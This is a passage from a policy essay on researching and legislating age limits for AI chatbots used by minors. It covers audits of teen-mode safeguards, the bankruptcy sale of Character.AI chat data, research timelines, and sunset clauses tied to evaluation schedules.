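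Outside researchers can audit a chatbot without company data. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) reports that researchers found the chatbot did not promptly report unsafe conversations to parents. Audits like this test whether a safeguard works as promised, but they cannot show what happens to the children who rely on it. A regulator could repeat them every few months.

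Privacy rules can make research harder. New York will require companies to delete age data immediately after a check, which protects users but removes the birth dates needed for a birthday comparison. Researchers would have to get those dates from participants or health records instead.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why a law should settle these questions early. The company filed in October, and Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that it was offering the chats for sale. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect the chats (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). On 2 December the company named a buyer for its apps, brand and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*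 (2026)). The chats are among the most relevant records for studying what happens when a company shuts minors out, and a bankruptcy sale is a bad way to decide who can read them. A law could require a company that closes or changes hands to place such records with an independent archive, which would give approved researchers access to anonymised extracts and delete the rest.

### Products that change faster than studies

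Winning a grant can take over a year, and ethical approval, data collection and publication add more time. Orben's team estimate that a study can take four years or more in all. The chatbot it tested may no longer be available by then.

Researchers could keep their results relevant for longer in three ways. They can test features that many products share, such as memory or flattery, instead of a brand. They can run a fixed open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so that the chatbot doesn't change during the trial, though by the end it will be older than the chatbots teenagers use at home. They can also set up one standing trial, with permanent staff and approvals, and add new features to it as they appear. These platform trials need a large investment, and Orben's team wrote that mental health funders were considering them but had not yet established any.

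Short repeated trials would also help. Four six-month trials of the same feature, each using the models current at the time, would show whether its effect is stable as models change, which a single two-year trial cannot show.

Governments have started to pay for some of this work, mostly on social media. DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots Final Report A* describes Britain's pilots of social media restrictions for 13- to 17-year-olds, a qualitative study by the research company Savanta. Interviews can show how families cope with a restriction and how children get round it, but not how large its effects are. Australia's regulator will keep following the children in its study until the end of 2027, and its questions already cover chatbots. Orben's team noted in 2025 that Britain was not yet supporting extensive research on how AI affects children.

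### A law that expires unless evidence supports it

A legislature that acts before the evidence is available can make the law expire after a set period unless legislators vote to renew it, informed by an independent evaluation. JCOTS recommends a milder step for Virginia, in which the data produced by a chatbot law, and the quality of those data, would be reviewed after one year.

The schedule should follow the order in which effects can appear:

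| When | What evaluators check | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law starts | Chatbot use and wellbeing, in this state and others | Delay the start |
| Year 1 | Whether test accounts of minors get through | Enforce the rule before judging it |
| Year 3 | Whether minors use chatbots less, counting exempt ones | Change the definition or the age checks |
| Year 5 | Harm, lost benefits, and costs to adults | Change the age, replace the rule or let it lapse |

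Lawmakers could also introduce a minimum age in a way that lets researchers measure its effect. Suppose that a minimum age of 16 applied only to people born on or after 1 March 2013. Teenagers born that February and that March would be almost the same age and usually in the same school year, but at 14 only the older group could use companion chatbots. Both groups would go through the other changes that happen at 18 at about the same time, so researchers could compare them at 15, 17 and 25 without those changes distorting the results. Some of the younger group would borrow an older friend's account, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. The law would also treat classmates born a few days apart differently, as every minimum age does for a while.

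The hardest part is choosing what happens to a law when the evidence is unclear. If it lapses, companies gain by keeping the evidence unclear. If it stays in force, it may last as long as COPPA's age limit has. One option is to let the law lapse only for companies that have opened their records to independent researchers and still shown no harm.

Legislators should also specify in advance how precise the evaluation must be. If a study of 400 teenagers finds no significant effect, the chatbot could still be harmful, harmless or helpful. The law could require an evaluation able to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which would take at least 3,140 participants, and extend the rule once, for a fixed period, if the evaluation did not reach that precision. Five years may still be too soon to see the benefit in children who have never used a chatbot, and Barnes and colleagues suspect a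 similar delay with Australia's law. The legislature could keep following these children after the vote, so that a later one could revise the age with better evidence.
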